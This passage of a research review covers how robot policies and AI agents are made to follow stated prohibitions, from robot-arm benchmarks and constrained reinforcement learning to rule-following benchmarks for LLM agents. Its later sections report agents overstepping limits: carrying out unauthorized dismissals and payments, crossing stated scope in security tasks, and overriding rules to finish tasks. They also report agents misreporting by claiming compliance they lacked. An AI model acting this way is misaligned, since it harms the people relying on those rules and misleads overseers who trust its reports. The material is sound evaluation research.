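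A harder test does not name the permitted option. Given "place any food except the chips on the plate", a policy that ignores the word "except" would choose the chips, and one that ignores the whole exclusion might still choose them. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces NegaBench, a simulated benchmark made up mostly of instructions of this kind. Its ten scenarios exclude an object, an attribute ("the drink that is not red"), a comparison ("not the nearest one"), a destination, or several at once. The robot has to complete the task and respect every exclusion, so standing still counts as failure.

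Li and colleagues first trained three VLAs on demonstrations with ordinary instructions only. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 92.77% of trials with ordinary instructions and 2.60% of trials with negated ones. It succeeded in 0.5% of trials on the two attribute tasks, one of which was to pick the cup that is not full. A robot able to pick up either cup would succeed about half the time by choosing at random. The low score suggests that mentioning the excluded object drew the robot towards it, as with OpenVLA's forbidden tasks.

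### Training a policy to respect exclusions

Li and colleagues' remedy, NegaAlign, adds small layers to a trained policy and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For π0.5, it adds eight layers, with 11.6 million weights in a model of 3.7 billion. It needs no demonstrations of the robot obeying a negated instruction. Instead, the researchers linked each negated instruction to one or two ordinary instructions that satisfy it and one that breaks it. For example, they linked "Place any food except the chips on the plate" to the instructions for the fries and the hamburger, which satisfy it, and to the instruction for the chips, which breaks it.

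Each added layer compresses the network's representation of the instruction into 256 numbers. It uses 224 of them to represent what the instruction is about, and from these it computes a replacement, which training pulls towards the representation of a permitted instruction. It uses the other 32 to decide whether the instruction is negated at all. That decision is a gate *g* between 0 and 1. If *h* is the representation of a word and Δ*h* is the proposed change, the layer passes on

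$$\tilde h = h + g\,\Delta h$$

Training pushes *g* towards 0 for ordinary instructions, which then pass through almost unchanged, and towards 1 for negated ones.

Most of the words' influence on π0.5's movements passes through its representation of the image, so changing the representation of the words is not enough. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking connections inside the network. When they blocked the direct connections from the words to the part that generates movements, the permitted and excluded instructions still led to different movements, at least when the blocked connections were in the deeper layers. When they blocked the connections from the words to the image representation, that difference almost disappeared.

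NegaAlign therefore also trains the representation of the image. It runs the original network twice on the same camera image, once with the permitted instruction and once with the excluded one. The parts of the image whose representations differ most between the two runs usually show the relevant objects, such as the fries and the chips. Training then adjusts the new layers so that the negated instruction gives those parts nearly the same representation as the permitted instruction. After training, the robot needs only the negated instruction.

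The researchers removed or changed one component at a time. The table gives π0.5's success rates on NegaBench in percent.

| Version | Ordinary instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No added layers | 92.77 | 2.60 |
| Full method, in the middle layers | 92.51 | 88.45 |
| Full method, in earlier layers | 92.26 | 85.10 |
| Full method, in later layers | 91.92 | 62.20 |
| Without the visual alignment | 91.27 | 21.35 |
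| With a simpler layer that has no gate | 40.52 | 86.65 |

The method loses most of its benefit without the visual alignment. If the gate is removed, the robot respects exclusions about as well but fails most ordinary instructions, because the layer changes those too. A test that used only negated instructions would not have revealed this interference.

Li and colleagues also trained each model directly on the ordinary demonstrations plus 800 of robots obeying negated instructions. The table compares success rates on negated instructions, in percent. GR00T is a robot model from NVIDIA.

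| Model | Ordinary demonstrations only | NegaAlign | Negated demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 1.05 | 57.75 | 68.85 |
| π0 | 15.40 | 63.30 | 71.25 |
| π0.5 | 2.60 | 88.45 | 88.60 |

NegaAlign matched the extra demonstrations on π0.5 and took 4.6 hours of training instead of 180. It did less well on the other two models. Even on π0.5, it reached only 58% on one of the two comparison tasks, which include putting a shoe other than the biggest one in a box, against 78% with the extra demonstrations.

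A simpler approach is to rewrite the instruction. Before each short sequence of movements, a small vision-language model with 2 billion parameters rewrote the instruction, based on the scene, as an ordinary command for π0.5. Success on negated instructions rose from 2.60% to 55.70% with no further training. But the model also rewrote ordinary instructions, and success on those fell from 92.77% to 71.58%.

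Li and colleagues conclude that rewriting is not an effective solution in their setting, but their examples suggest that the particular rewriter was as much at fault as the idea. It turned "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate", and it returned one instruction with two exclusions unchanged. On the attribute tasks, where the rewriter only had to name the other drink or cup, the robot succeeded in 94% of trials, about the same as with NegaAlign. A rewriter trained for the job, like the upper model in Shi and colleagues' two-level robot, would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

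NegaAlign also worked on a real robot arm. Over five household tasks with 50 trials each, π0.5's success on negated instructions rose from 31 of 250 (12.4%) to 222 of 250 (88.8%), while its success on ordinary instructions barely changed, from 229 of 250 to 227. When told to put a bowl other than the stainless-steel one in the microwave, the robot went from 0 successes in 50 trials to 48. It still put the steel bowl in the microwave in 23 of 25 trials when told to, so the training had not simply taught it to avoid steel bowls.

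### How far the repair reaches

These are large improvements, but the tests used the same prohibitions the layers were trained on. In simulation, NegaAlign was trained on thirteen negated instructions, and the benchmark uses the same thirteen, apart from small differences such as "don't" for "do not". On the real arm, the five test sentences were identical to the five training sentences, and only the arrangement of the scene varied. Li and colleagues say they aim to adapt a policy to "a given set of target negated instructions", and they report no tests with new wordings or new exclusions.

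The layers may have learned what "except" means, or they may have learned only which permitted behaviour goes with each of thirteen sentences. A program with a lookup table could replace each negated sentence with its permitted partner before the policy received it. This should work about as well as π0.5 does on ordinary instructions, which is slightly better than NegaAlign. The scores therefore cannot show which the layers learned.

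Telling the robot to pick up the drink that is not green would help to separate these explanations. The layers were trained on "pick up the drink that is not red", with a red drink and a green one on the table. If they learned something general about exclusion, the robot should now take the red drink. π0.5 can already pick up both.

Jang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a related problem, getting a robot to hold still when it has no task, and found that the training had only a narrow effect. They fine-tuned GR00T on demonstrations in which they replaced 15% of the instructions with blanks, neutral sentences or random letters, and made holding still the correct response to those. After this training, the robot completed no tasks in 1,800 trials with a blank, "do something" or "xxx" as the instruction, although its arm often drifted. A copy without this training completed a task in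 60.5% to 63.0% of such trials.

The researchers then gave the robot ordinary-looking commands that named an object missing from the scene. It started moving every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials, about as often as the copy without the special training. It had learned to recognize non-instructions, but not to check whether it could carry out an instruction. *Leap-VLA* reports closing part of this gap by adding training examples that pair a scene with an instruction about a missing object and have the robot stay idle.

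For the owner of the home robot, NegaAlign's main limitation is that someone has to know the prohibition before training. They also have to supply a permitted alternative that the robot can already carry out. The method could suit a manufacturer with a fixed list of hazards, such as metal in microwaves, but it does not let an owner state a new rule that the robot follows immediately.

### Putting the rule before every command

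In NegaBench, each exclusion is part of the command it restricts. But an owner who gives a standing rule on Monday, such as "never put anything on the stove", will say only "put the shopping away" on Tuesday. These experiments don't test whether a robot would still follow the rule the next day, and even language models can stop following a prohibition over a long conversation. Software could avoid the need for memory by adding the rule to every command.

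Jang and colleagues tested a conditional prohibition, "if no task is given do not move", by putting it before the rest of the instruction. None of the six policies ever held still when the rest was left blank or said only "do something" or "xxx". Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than they had without the rule. The researchers conclude that the policies treated the rule as part of the task description.

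Stating the rule also made some policies worse at following ordinary instructions, which it should not have affected. π0.5's success rate on these instructions stayed at 96%, but Fast-WAM's fell from 95.5% to 82%, Evo-1's from 92% to 80%, and the small policy SmolVLA's from 75.5% to 1%. By the tests of adoption and interference, SmolVLA's owner would have done better not to state the rule.

Jang and colleagues tried only one phrasing, and holding still is especially hard for policies that have never practised it. Following the stove rule means putting an object somewhere else, which these policies do all the time. They might manage that better, but none of the experiments combines such a rule with many different commands. For a system built on a model like OpenVLA, Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction.

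## Reinforcement learning with constraints written in words

Most of the demonstrations used to train the robots above never showed the same scene and task under two different rules, so they gave the robots little chance to learn what a rule changes. Reinforcement learning makes such experience easy to produce, because an agent in a simulator generates its own attempts, and engineers can give it a new rule for each attempt and count the violations.

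### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) scores the agent twice at each step, with a reward for doing the task and a cost for breaking a rule. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward under policy π and J_C(π) for the expected total cost. The problem, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states it, is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

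where *d* is a limit that the designer chooses.

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by walking through lava, which gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, or by taking a detour, which gives a reward of 7 and no cost. Its expected cost must be at most 1. If the agent takes the lava route with probability *p*, its expected reward is 7 + 3*p* and its expected cost is 3*p*, so *p* can be at most one third.

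| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lava | 10 | 3 | No |
| Always the detour | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Lava on one trip in three | 8 | 1 | Yes |

The best policy walks through lava on a third of its trips. Someone who had said "never walk through lava" would call that disobedience, although the agent has solved its problem perfectly. A limit of zero would mean "never", because costs can't be negative, so their average is zero only if every cost is zero. But training only meets the limit approximately, and when actions have uncertain results, a limit of zero may rule out every useful policy. One compromise is to assign a cost of 1 to any trip that touches lava, however briefly. J_C is then the probability that a trip breaks the rule, and a limit of 0.01 allows this on one trip in a hundred.

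The usual way to train such an agent is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian charges λ, which is never negative, for each unit of expected cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training changes the policy to increase L, and it raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers λ while the cost is below it. In the lava example, L = 7 + λ + 3*p*(1 − λ). The agent maximizes L by always taking the lava route when λ is below 1 and always taking the detour when λ is above 1. When λ is 1, L is 8 for every *p*. The agent can therefore swing between the two routes during training as λ moves back and forth across 1. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which proposes another way to make robot policies safer, criticizes the Lagrangian for oscillating and for enforcing constraints only in expectation.

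A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. With a penalty of 1.5 per unit of cost, the lava route is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and the agent takes the detour. But if the lava route's reward later rises to 12, the route is worth 7.5 and the agent takes it every time. The designer would have to set a new penalty whenever the task changed. In a CMDP, the cost limit stays the same and training finds the new penalty, here about 1.67 per unit.

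### Turning a sentence into a map of forbidden places

A CMDP needs a cost function, and writing one usually requires a programmer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) instead trained agents to follow constraints given as sentences. Their benchmark, HazardWorld, includes a 13 by 13 grid where an agent collects a ball, a box and a key among patches of lava, water and grass. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 squares around it.

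Crowd workers saw a picture of the grid and the basic facts of a rule, then wrote the rule in their own words. After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 984 sentences expressing three types of constraint. Budgetary constraints limit how often the agent may enter a kind of square, for example by allowing it onto lava at most five times. Relational constraints set a minimum distance between the agent and something else. Sequential constraints forbid something only after an earlier event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

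Each training episode combined a random map with a random constraint, so the agent could not guess the rule from the scene.

The agent has two parts, an interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter reads the sentence and the visible squares and produces a mask that marks each square as forbidden or allowed. It also predicts a threshold, the number of times the agent may enter a forbidden square. For sequential constraints, the interpreter has a memory, so it can start marking water as forbidden once the agent has walked on grass. The policy network uses the visible squares, the mask, the threshold and a running count of violations to choose a move.

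The researchers first trained the interpreter on trajectories from a random agent, using a hand-written cost function to supply the correct masks and thresholds. They then trained the policy, using the interpreter to provide the costs. Their algorithm alternates between increasing the reward and moving the policy back within the limit, rather than using a Lagrangian.

For the main test, they used 787 of the sentences in training and held back 197, which they paired with 5,000 new maps. They also changed the reward for the key from 3 to −3. The interpreter stayed fixed, but the policy continued training with the new reward, without access to the true costs.

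One baseline took the sentence as direct input, without a mask or threshold, and was trained with the same constrained algorithm. A second had the same network but ignored costs in training, and a third moved at random. Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The baseline without a mask broke more constraints and in most cases failed to improve its reward on the new task, although it had almost as many weights. The explicit map of forbidden squares seems to explain the difference, much as labelled object scores helped the robot arm in Stepputtis and colleagues' work find the blue cup.

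This experiment is good evidence for generalization to new wordings, but only for that, because every test rule was a rewording of one the agent could have encountered in training. The policy also kept learning during the main test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone gives a rule to a policy that has finished training.

A smaller experiment comes closer. The researchers gave the agent several constraints at once by adding their masks together, keeping the old reward and doing no further training. The agent had trained with only one constraint at a time, so the combination was new to it, although each constraint was familiar. It still earned more reward and broke fewer constraints than the baselines.

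### Working out the cost from the words

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the hand-written cost function that Yang and colleagues needed to train their interpreter. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, condenses the constraint to a plain statement of what it forbids. A smaller language model then turns that statement and a short description of what the agent is currently doing into two lists of numbers. If the lists are similar enough, the system records a violation. A Lagrangian method then trains the policy on these predicted costs.

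On the grid, the predictions caught 98% of violations, and about 90% of predicted violations were real. Condensing the sentence reduced agents' average violations per episode from 6.8 to 3.2 on a map filled with lava except for one winding path.

Treating similarity as a violation suits prohibitions, because "the agent is on lava" resembles "avoid lava". It would probably fail for requirements such as "stay on the path", because an agent that obeyed the rule would match it closely and be penalized.

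Some agents trained on predicted costs broke fewer rules than agents trained on true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the predictor flagged some risky but allowed actions, which made the policy more cautious. If so, the improvement came partly from interference with actions the rule did not forbid.

Their main experiments used 20 constraints per task and did not test constraints held back from training. A single λ covered all 20, so training could satisfy the limit on average by obeying most of the constraints and regularly breaking one that greatly reduced reward when obeyed.

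Another difficulty is that many rules concern a whole sequence of events. If the rule is "after you touch lava, don't step on grass", the agent learns little about the lava from a cost that arrives only with the final step onto grass. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, worked on this problem using over 200 constraints, including some that need arithmetic, such as losing three health points for each step on lava and two for each on grass. They trained one network to represent the agent's whole history and another to represent the sentence, so that a history that breaks a rule has a representation close to that rule's. A third component spreads the cost of a violation over the earlier steps that led to it. In the lava and grass example, it assigned a fairly high cost to stepping on lava, and small, growing costs as the agent approached the grass.

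A violation ended the episode, so the average cost was the probability of breaking the rule. The table gives this probability as a percentage for three constrained training algorithms, each trained on either the true cost or the predicted cost.

| Task | Algorithm | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | PPO-Lagrangian | 61 | 28 |
| Grid | CPPO-PID | 40 | 28 |
| Grid | FOCOPS | 58 | 48 |
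| Simulated robot | PPO-Lagrangian | 26 | 19 |
| Simulated robot | CPPO-PID | 35 | 11 |
| Simulated robot | FOCOPS | 41 | 10 |

An agent that ignored the constraints broke them in 88% of episodes on the grid and 32% with the robot. Two of the three algorithms therefore broke the robot's constraints more often than this agent, even when given the true cost. With predicted costs, rewards were about the same or higher. Most of the gain came from spreading the cost over time. Without that component, PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate on the grid rose from 28% to 56%.

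The home robot may have to start obeying the stove rule while it is still in the hallway. A policy that learns the future cost of an action can turn towards the dining table early, but predicting costs well does not guarantee that it will. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* used a vision-language model to score images of the scene during training, and reports safety gains but no anticipation of coming violations.

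Dong and colleagues provide weaker evidence of generalization than HazardWorld does. They split their data by history-sentence pairs, so a test sentence could also have appeared in training with a different history. Their cost predictor could still recognize violations in a new grid with a wall of lava, but they used it to train a policy there, so the test doesn't show that a policy transfers. Even on the original grid, the best agents broke their rule in more than a quarter of episodes.

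Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose a similar method for language-model agents, in which the agent instead infers its constraints from good and bad demonstrations. They tested it on a grid of 25 rooms described in text, with one dangerous room at first and a second added later. A version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered a dangerous room, but it succeeded only 20% of the time, and an agent that rarely reaches its goal can easily avoid violations. With a hand-coded constraint, the same model succeeded 90% of the time and averaged less than one violation in ten episodes. The agent learned about the second dangerous room from new demonstrations as training continued, so the experiment does not test whether an agent can adopt a stated rule.

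### Rules written as formulas

The strongest results on unfamiliar rules come from agents that take a formula instead of a sentence. Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, which are simple facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "something is on the stove". It joins them with words like "and" and "not", and with operators for time. G means "always", F means "eventually", and *a* U *b* means that *a* holds until *b* happens, and *b* does happen. Two of the owner's possible instructions become

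$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{on\_stove} \qquad\qquad \neg\,\text{door\_answered} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{fridge\_closed}$$

The first is the stove rule. The second is "close the fridge before you answer the door".

A standard program converts any such formula into an automaton, a small diagram of stages that records how much of the formula the agent has satisfied. For each stage, the program derives what the agent should reach next and what it must avoid on the way. For the fridge, that means reaching "fridge closed" while avoiding "door answered". The policy only has to learn to reach some things while avoiding others, without learning what "until" means. It can practise on random pairs of things to reach and avoid before anyone writes the formula.

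In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called GenZ-LTL this way. Without further training, it succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials on 16 complex formulas that were not in its training, and broke the formula in at most 2%. The tests used a grid of letters and a simulation where a robot drives among coloured zones.

GenZ-LTL simplifies the policy's input. The robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour, but the policy receives only two sets of readings, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zone to avoid. If green becomes forbidden instead of blue, the policy still receives the same kind of input. HazardWorld's mask similarly marks the forbidden squares for the policy, so only the interpreter has to work out what the sentence means.

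The method also replaces the limit on average cost with an estimate of the worst violation the agent will reach from its current position, which training tries to keep at zero wherever a safe path exists. This makes the lava route unacceptable however rarely the agent takes it. The penalty weight λ depends on the situation and the current subgoal, so good behaviour under one rule doesn't offset violations of another. Training is still approximate, so some violations remain. On endless tasks with a permanent prohibition in the coloured zones, in episodes ten times as long as those in training, GenZ-LTL broke the prohibition in 3% to 7% of trials, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL, an earlier method. These trials are a fair test of whether the agent keeps obeying a prohibition, at least within one long episode.

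A policy that looks only one step ahead, such as GenZ-LTL, can fail when an early action makes a later step impossible. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, changed the coloured zones so that entering a purple one made all the green ones disappear. On three tasks that required planning around this, GenZ-LTL's success rate fell to between 49% and 65%. Their own policy, StructLTL, takes into account the later steps as well as the current one, and succeeded in 92% to 94% of trials.

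StructLTL also handles new combinations of conditions. In a simulated warehouse with crates and vases, it trained on goals that combined at most two propositions, such as being in a certain region while carrying a crate. On six tasks that combined three, it succeeded in 77% to 97% of trials, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL. StructLTL treats violations less strictly, because it subtracts 1 from the reward for a violation and has no separate cost.

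*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to propositions with adjustable values, such as "the cube is at position *x*", so the policy can follow formulas about positions it did not practise. In the hardest environments, which include robotic manipulation and groups of drones, adding the method raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97%.

These systems reach the third grade of generalization in one sense, since a user can write a formula with a structure nobody used in training. But much of this generalization comes from the automaton, which reduces every kind of rule to reaching and avoiding. The policy itself is closer to the second grade, since it applies practised skills in new combinations. All three systems also assume that a known function determines which propositions are true, and that the basic vocabulary is fixed before training.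 "Ask me before you throw away any paper" is easy to write as a formula only if the robot can already detect that it has asked and that it is holding paper.

A person or program also has to translate the owner's sentence into a formula. A modern language model could do much of this, but if it produced the wrong formula, the policy would reliably follow the wrong rule. But a person can read the formula and check it before the robot moves. Withdrawing a rule should also be simple, since the owner can delete its clause and the program can build a new automaton, though none of the experiments described here tests withdrawal.

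### Constrained training of robot policies

VLAs would be a natural place to combine these methods with ordinary language and camera images, but so far constrained training has mostly made them follow rules that designers choose in advance. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which trains a policy to maximize its task reward while keeping several kinds of cost below separate limits. Its designers define unsafe events, then provoke unsafe behaviour and build the costs from it.

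*ShieldVLA* measures how far the robot is from the boundary of safe behaviour and makes the cost grow with the distance beyond it, so a light touch counts for less than a collision. It fine-tunes the policy to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping total violations in each attempt low, and it does not need an explicit model of how the robot's actions change its surroundings. Training can itself be dangerous, because an agent learns from costs by incurring them, and in a real kitchen that could cause harm. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the policy on simulated attempts generated by a learned model of the world.

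These methods are useful for making a robot generally safer, but much weaker for telling it a rule. The sentence in a VLA's input still describes the task, while the rule is in the cost function, which only engineers can change. Fine-tuning could make such a policy avoid stoves in kitchens it has never seen, but this would only generalize one rule to new situations, and would not help the owner add another rule forbidding the windowsill.

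Training with constraints also does not guarantee that the robot will follow them once it is running. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft goal and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on a probabilistic model, so it adds a layer that enforces constraints during operation. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes constrained training and enforcement during operation as complementary, since a policy trained under constraints proposes fewer unsafe actions and needs fewer interventions.

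### What the separate rule costs

The best argument for this approach is that it keeps the rule separate from the reward. A team can train an agent to interpret "stay away from the lava" on one task and keep that ability when the task changes, as Yang and colleagues did when the key became worthless. The team can also combine rules without a new training run for each combination. The reward still gives the agent an incentive to find another way to finish the job instead of standing still, which cloned policies lack because they have no reward.

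This approach takes a great deal of practice. Yang and colleagues' policy trained for 2,500 updates of 10,000 steps each, or 25 million steps, to cross a grid with four possible moves. At one step per second, a physical robot would need more than nine months. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the resulting policy takes the rule as an input. If it does, the manufacturer can train it once, in simulation, and each owner can then add rules without further training. If the training instead builds in one particular rule, as in the VLA work, it has to be repeated for every rule.

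The violations that the limit allows on average are a smaller problem than they seem, because a designer can set the limit near zero, count any violation as a full one, or use a worst-case standard, as Guo and colleagues do. The measured failures are more worrying because they occur even when the formal constraint allows no violations. A 3% violation rate might be acceptable for a robot that must keep shopping off a cold hob, but not for one that works beside a lit burner.

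The fixed vocabulary is the harder limit for the home robot. If its makers had included "something is on the stove" among its propositions and trained it under many different rules, it could probably adopt the stove rule at once and plan around a full counter. But if the owner said, "Don't put anything on the chair where the cat sleeps," a system like PlatoLTL could accept the chair's position as a value, provided it already had a proposition about placing objects at a position. Something else would have to work out which chair the owner meant.

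## Obeying a rule that is in the prompt

The owner's sentence can go directly into the context window of an agent built on a language model, which is all the text the model can read at once. The agent therefore doesn't need a predefined proposition for the chair where the cat sleeps. If *k* is the rule and *s* is the rest of the text, adding the rule changes the agent's behaviour from π(a | s, θ) to π(a | k, s, θ) without changing the weights *θ*.

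A rule in the prompt affects what a model does because of instruction training, in which developers train the model further on requests paired with suitable responses. For example, the same letter may appear with "summarize this in one sentence", "summarize this in French" and "summarize this without naming anyone". A model that ignored the instruction would do badly on such data, whereas a robot policy could ignore instructions and still do well on most demonstration data. With enough kinds of instruction, the model learns to respond even to ones that never appeared in training.

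Agents can follow a rule in the prompt even when the existing examples all go against it. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tests agents that add code to existing projects. In one experiment, all six comparable pieces of code in the project followed one convention, and the rule required the opposite one. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol followed the existing code in all 60 runs. They followed the rule in all 60 runs when it was in the task description, and in all 60 when it was in an instruction file that the surrounding software loads automatically. This is very clear evidence that the agents adopted the rule, because their default behavior would have broken it every time. However, each run tested only one convention, and following the rule did not stop the agent from finishing its task.

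### Having a rule and following it

An agent may not comply with a rule even when the rule is in its context window. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TellOnce*, using one person's conversations with coding agents over about two months. They collected 142 cases in which the user's correction could be matched with behaviour that violated it, and made 19 test tasks from these, with 29 checks on matters such as file cleanup, workflow and style. They removed the relevant preference from each task's prompt and supplied it in different ways, or not at all. The table gives average compliance across six models.

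| What the agent received | Checks satisfied (%) |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6 |
| Up to five past corrections, retrieved by a memory system called Mem0 | 42.5 |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0 |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0 |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria, and a checker that applied them | 70.1 |

The agents would have satisfied nearly a third of the checks without the rules in their context. Adding all the rules raised compliance by 23.4 points, about a third of the possible improvement, but the agents still failed 45% of the checks.

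Removing the irrelevant rules did not help. The one-point difference amounts to about two results out of 174, so finding the relevant rule in a list this short was probably not the main difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues describe two common failures. In one, the agent acknowledges the correction or repeats the rule in its plan, but its final answer or files still break the rule. For example, a user has asked the agent to delete its debugging files before stopping, and the agent leaves them behind again. In the other, the agent recognizes the preference but treats it as less important than finishing the immediate task.

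The best condition combined rules that had explicit criteria with a checker that evaluated the agents' behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of clearer rules alone. The absolute rates are also weak evidence about rules in general, because all the preferences came from one user and the researchers chose ones that had repeatedly caused trouble.

In later experiments, while developing a system that turns corrections into checks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol its learned rules as plain text. On one benchmark, the model broke at least one preference in 58.7% of rounds, compared with 100% without any memory of the corrections. It scored 78.1 on the tasks themselves with the rules and 77.8 without them, so by that measure the rules interfered little.

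Agents doing office work fail in similar ways. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in fictional companies and gave them 65 tasks, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Operative details, such as who may approve a payment, changed for every task, so an agent could not rely on a handbook it had seen before. Software checked the files, messages and records the agent left.

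One handbook allowed staff to begin dismissing an employee only with written authorization from one of two named people. A vice president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for the required authorization, found none, and went ahead anyway.

In another task, any listed expense over $5,000 required a manager's approval. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the only approval for a $7,500 item came from the analyst who had spent the money. It then mistook the analyst for the company's financial controller and cleared the item. Both agents had retrieved the facts they needed, but the first failed to act on them and the second reasoned incorrectly. A reminder of the rule would probably help only the first.

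The agents' own reports were poor evidence that they had followed the rules. In nearly every failed run that Panavas and colleagues read, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the section it had broken.

### When the rule prevents the agent from finishing

The home robot can easily follow the stove rule when the counter is empty. The rule is much harder to follow when the owner says "put the shopping away" and the stove is the only free surface. The robot should then leave the job unfinished and tell the owner.

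*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios of this kind. In each one, the agent can finish the task only by changing something that a rule protects, such as a payment that still lacks a signature. The user is away and has no authority to lift the rule, so the agent has to do what it can and report back. In one version, the user states the rule in the request. In another, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to, and the work tools show which items the rule covers.

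The researchers also varied the pressure to finish. In the ordinary condition, a run ended when the agent stopped. In the other, the agent received instructions at the start to work until the task was done, and if it stopped early, the software sent it a message to continue, up to six times. Each message was labelled as automatic and not from the user. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the rule, averaged over 12 models with downloadable weights.

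| Where the rule was | Ordinary condition | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| In an internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |

The agents rarely broke a document's rule because they had missed it. Of the violations under pressure, 98.3% came from runs in which the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. Another language model examined a sample of 98 such violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written down the rule before acting. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

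Models varied widely around these averages. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Without the pressure, six models broke such rules in at least half of their runs, and the other six in at most 6.2%. Putting a rule in a document in the context window therefore does not inevitably lead a model to ignore it.

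Half of the added violations occurred before the software first sent the agent back to work, so the opening instructions were enough to cause them. Automatic messages that did not ask the agent to continue made almost no difference. An instruction to finish is in the context window along with the rule, and nothing in the model's calculation guarantees that the rule will have more influence on what the agent does.

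Agents do sometimes follow rules in documents. In the coding experiment in *Precedent or Intent?*, they followed the instruction file every time. The surrounding software loaded that file as instructions, whereas the agents in Unfinished-Bench found the rule while reading about their work. The rule in the coding experiment also didn't block the task, so either difference could explain the better result.

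In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that the way software delivers a rule affects whether a model follows it. They put conflicting rules in different parts of a coding agent's input. Across nine models, rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in project files and in the user's message did equally well on average. All three usually prevailed over rules in descriptions of tools or reusable skills. An owner who wants a rule followed should therefore try to have it loaded as an instruction rather than leave it in a document for the agent to find.

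But stating the rule directly is not always enough. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two versions of 30 simulated, authorized security assessments. In one version, the agent had no restrictions. In the other, the request stated what was out of scope, and the agent could reach its objective only by crossing that boundary. The unrestricted version measures whether the agent can do the task, so the paper can report ability and obedience separately. The table shows results for four of the eight models, in percent.

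| Model | Reached the objective with no restrictions | Stayed within the stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1 | 34.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2 | 86.7 |

Trinity stayed in scope most often, but it could seldom complete the task even when everything was allowed, much as a robot can keep the stove clear by doing very little. Opus and Sonnet make a better comparison because both were capable, and one obeyed twice as often as the other.

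Across all eight models, Caldwell and colleagues counted violations in 558 of 1,440 restricted runs. In 227 of these, the agent submitted an answer it could have obtained only by violating the restriction. A language-model judge identified the other 331, including runs in which the agent tried a forbidden action and failed. A human expert checked a sample of 50 of the judge's positive findings and agreed with 36, so the true number of violations is probably somewhat lower. Writing the restrictions as a formal list instead of a casual request made no consistent difference.

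These rates are much higher than the 4.7% for rules stated by the user in Unfinished-Bench. The models and tasks differed, and ScopeBench also counts unsuccessful attempts, while Unfinished-Bench counts only changes to the protected item. Both benchmarks remove every permitted way of finishing the task, so an agent with a permitted alternative would presumably break the rule less often.

### Rules that contradict trained habits

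A rule can also conflict with a habit the model learned in training. Chat models tend to use bullet points, add comments to code and answer questions correctly, because developers trained them on responses that do. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions in English and Chinese that go against such habits. One asks for ten pieces of advice in a single paragraph with no list. Another asks the model to answer ten easy questions and get exactly half of them wrong.

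The best of the 22 models, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, scored 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0% in English on the questions that required wrong answers. Reasoning before answering generally helped. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons scored 54.2% in English, compared with 40.3% for the version that does not, and the gap in Chinese was nearly twice as large. Zhang and colleagues think reasoning lets a model reconsider habits it acquired in training.

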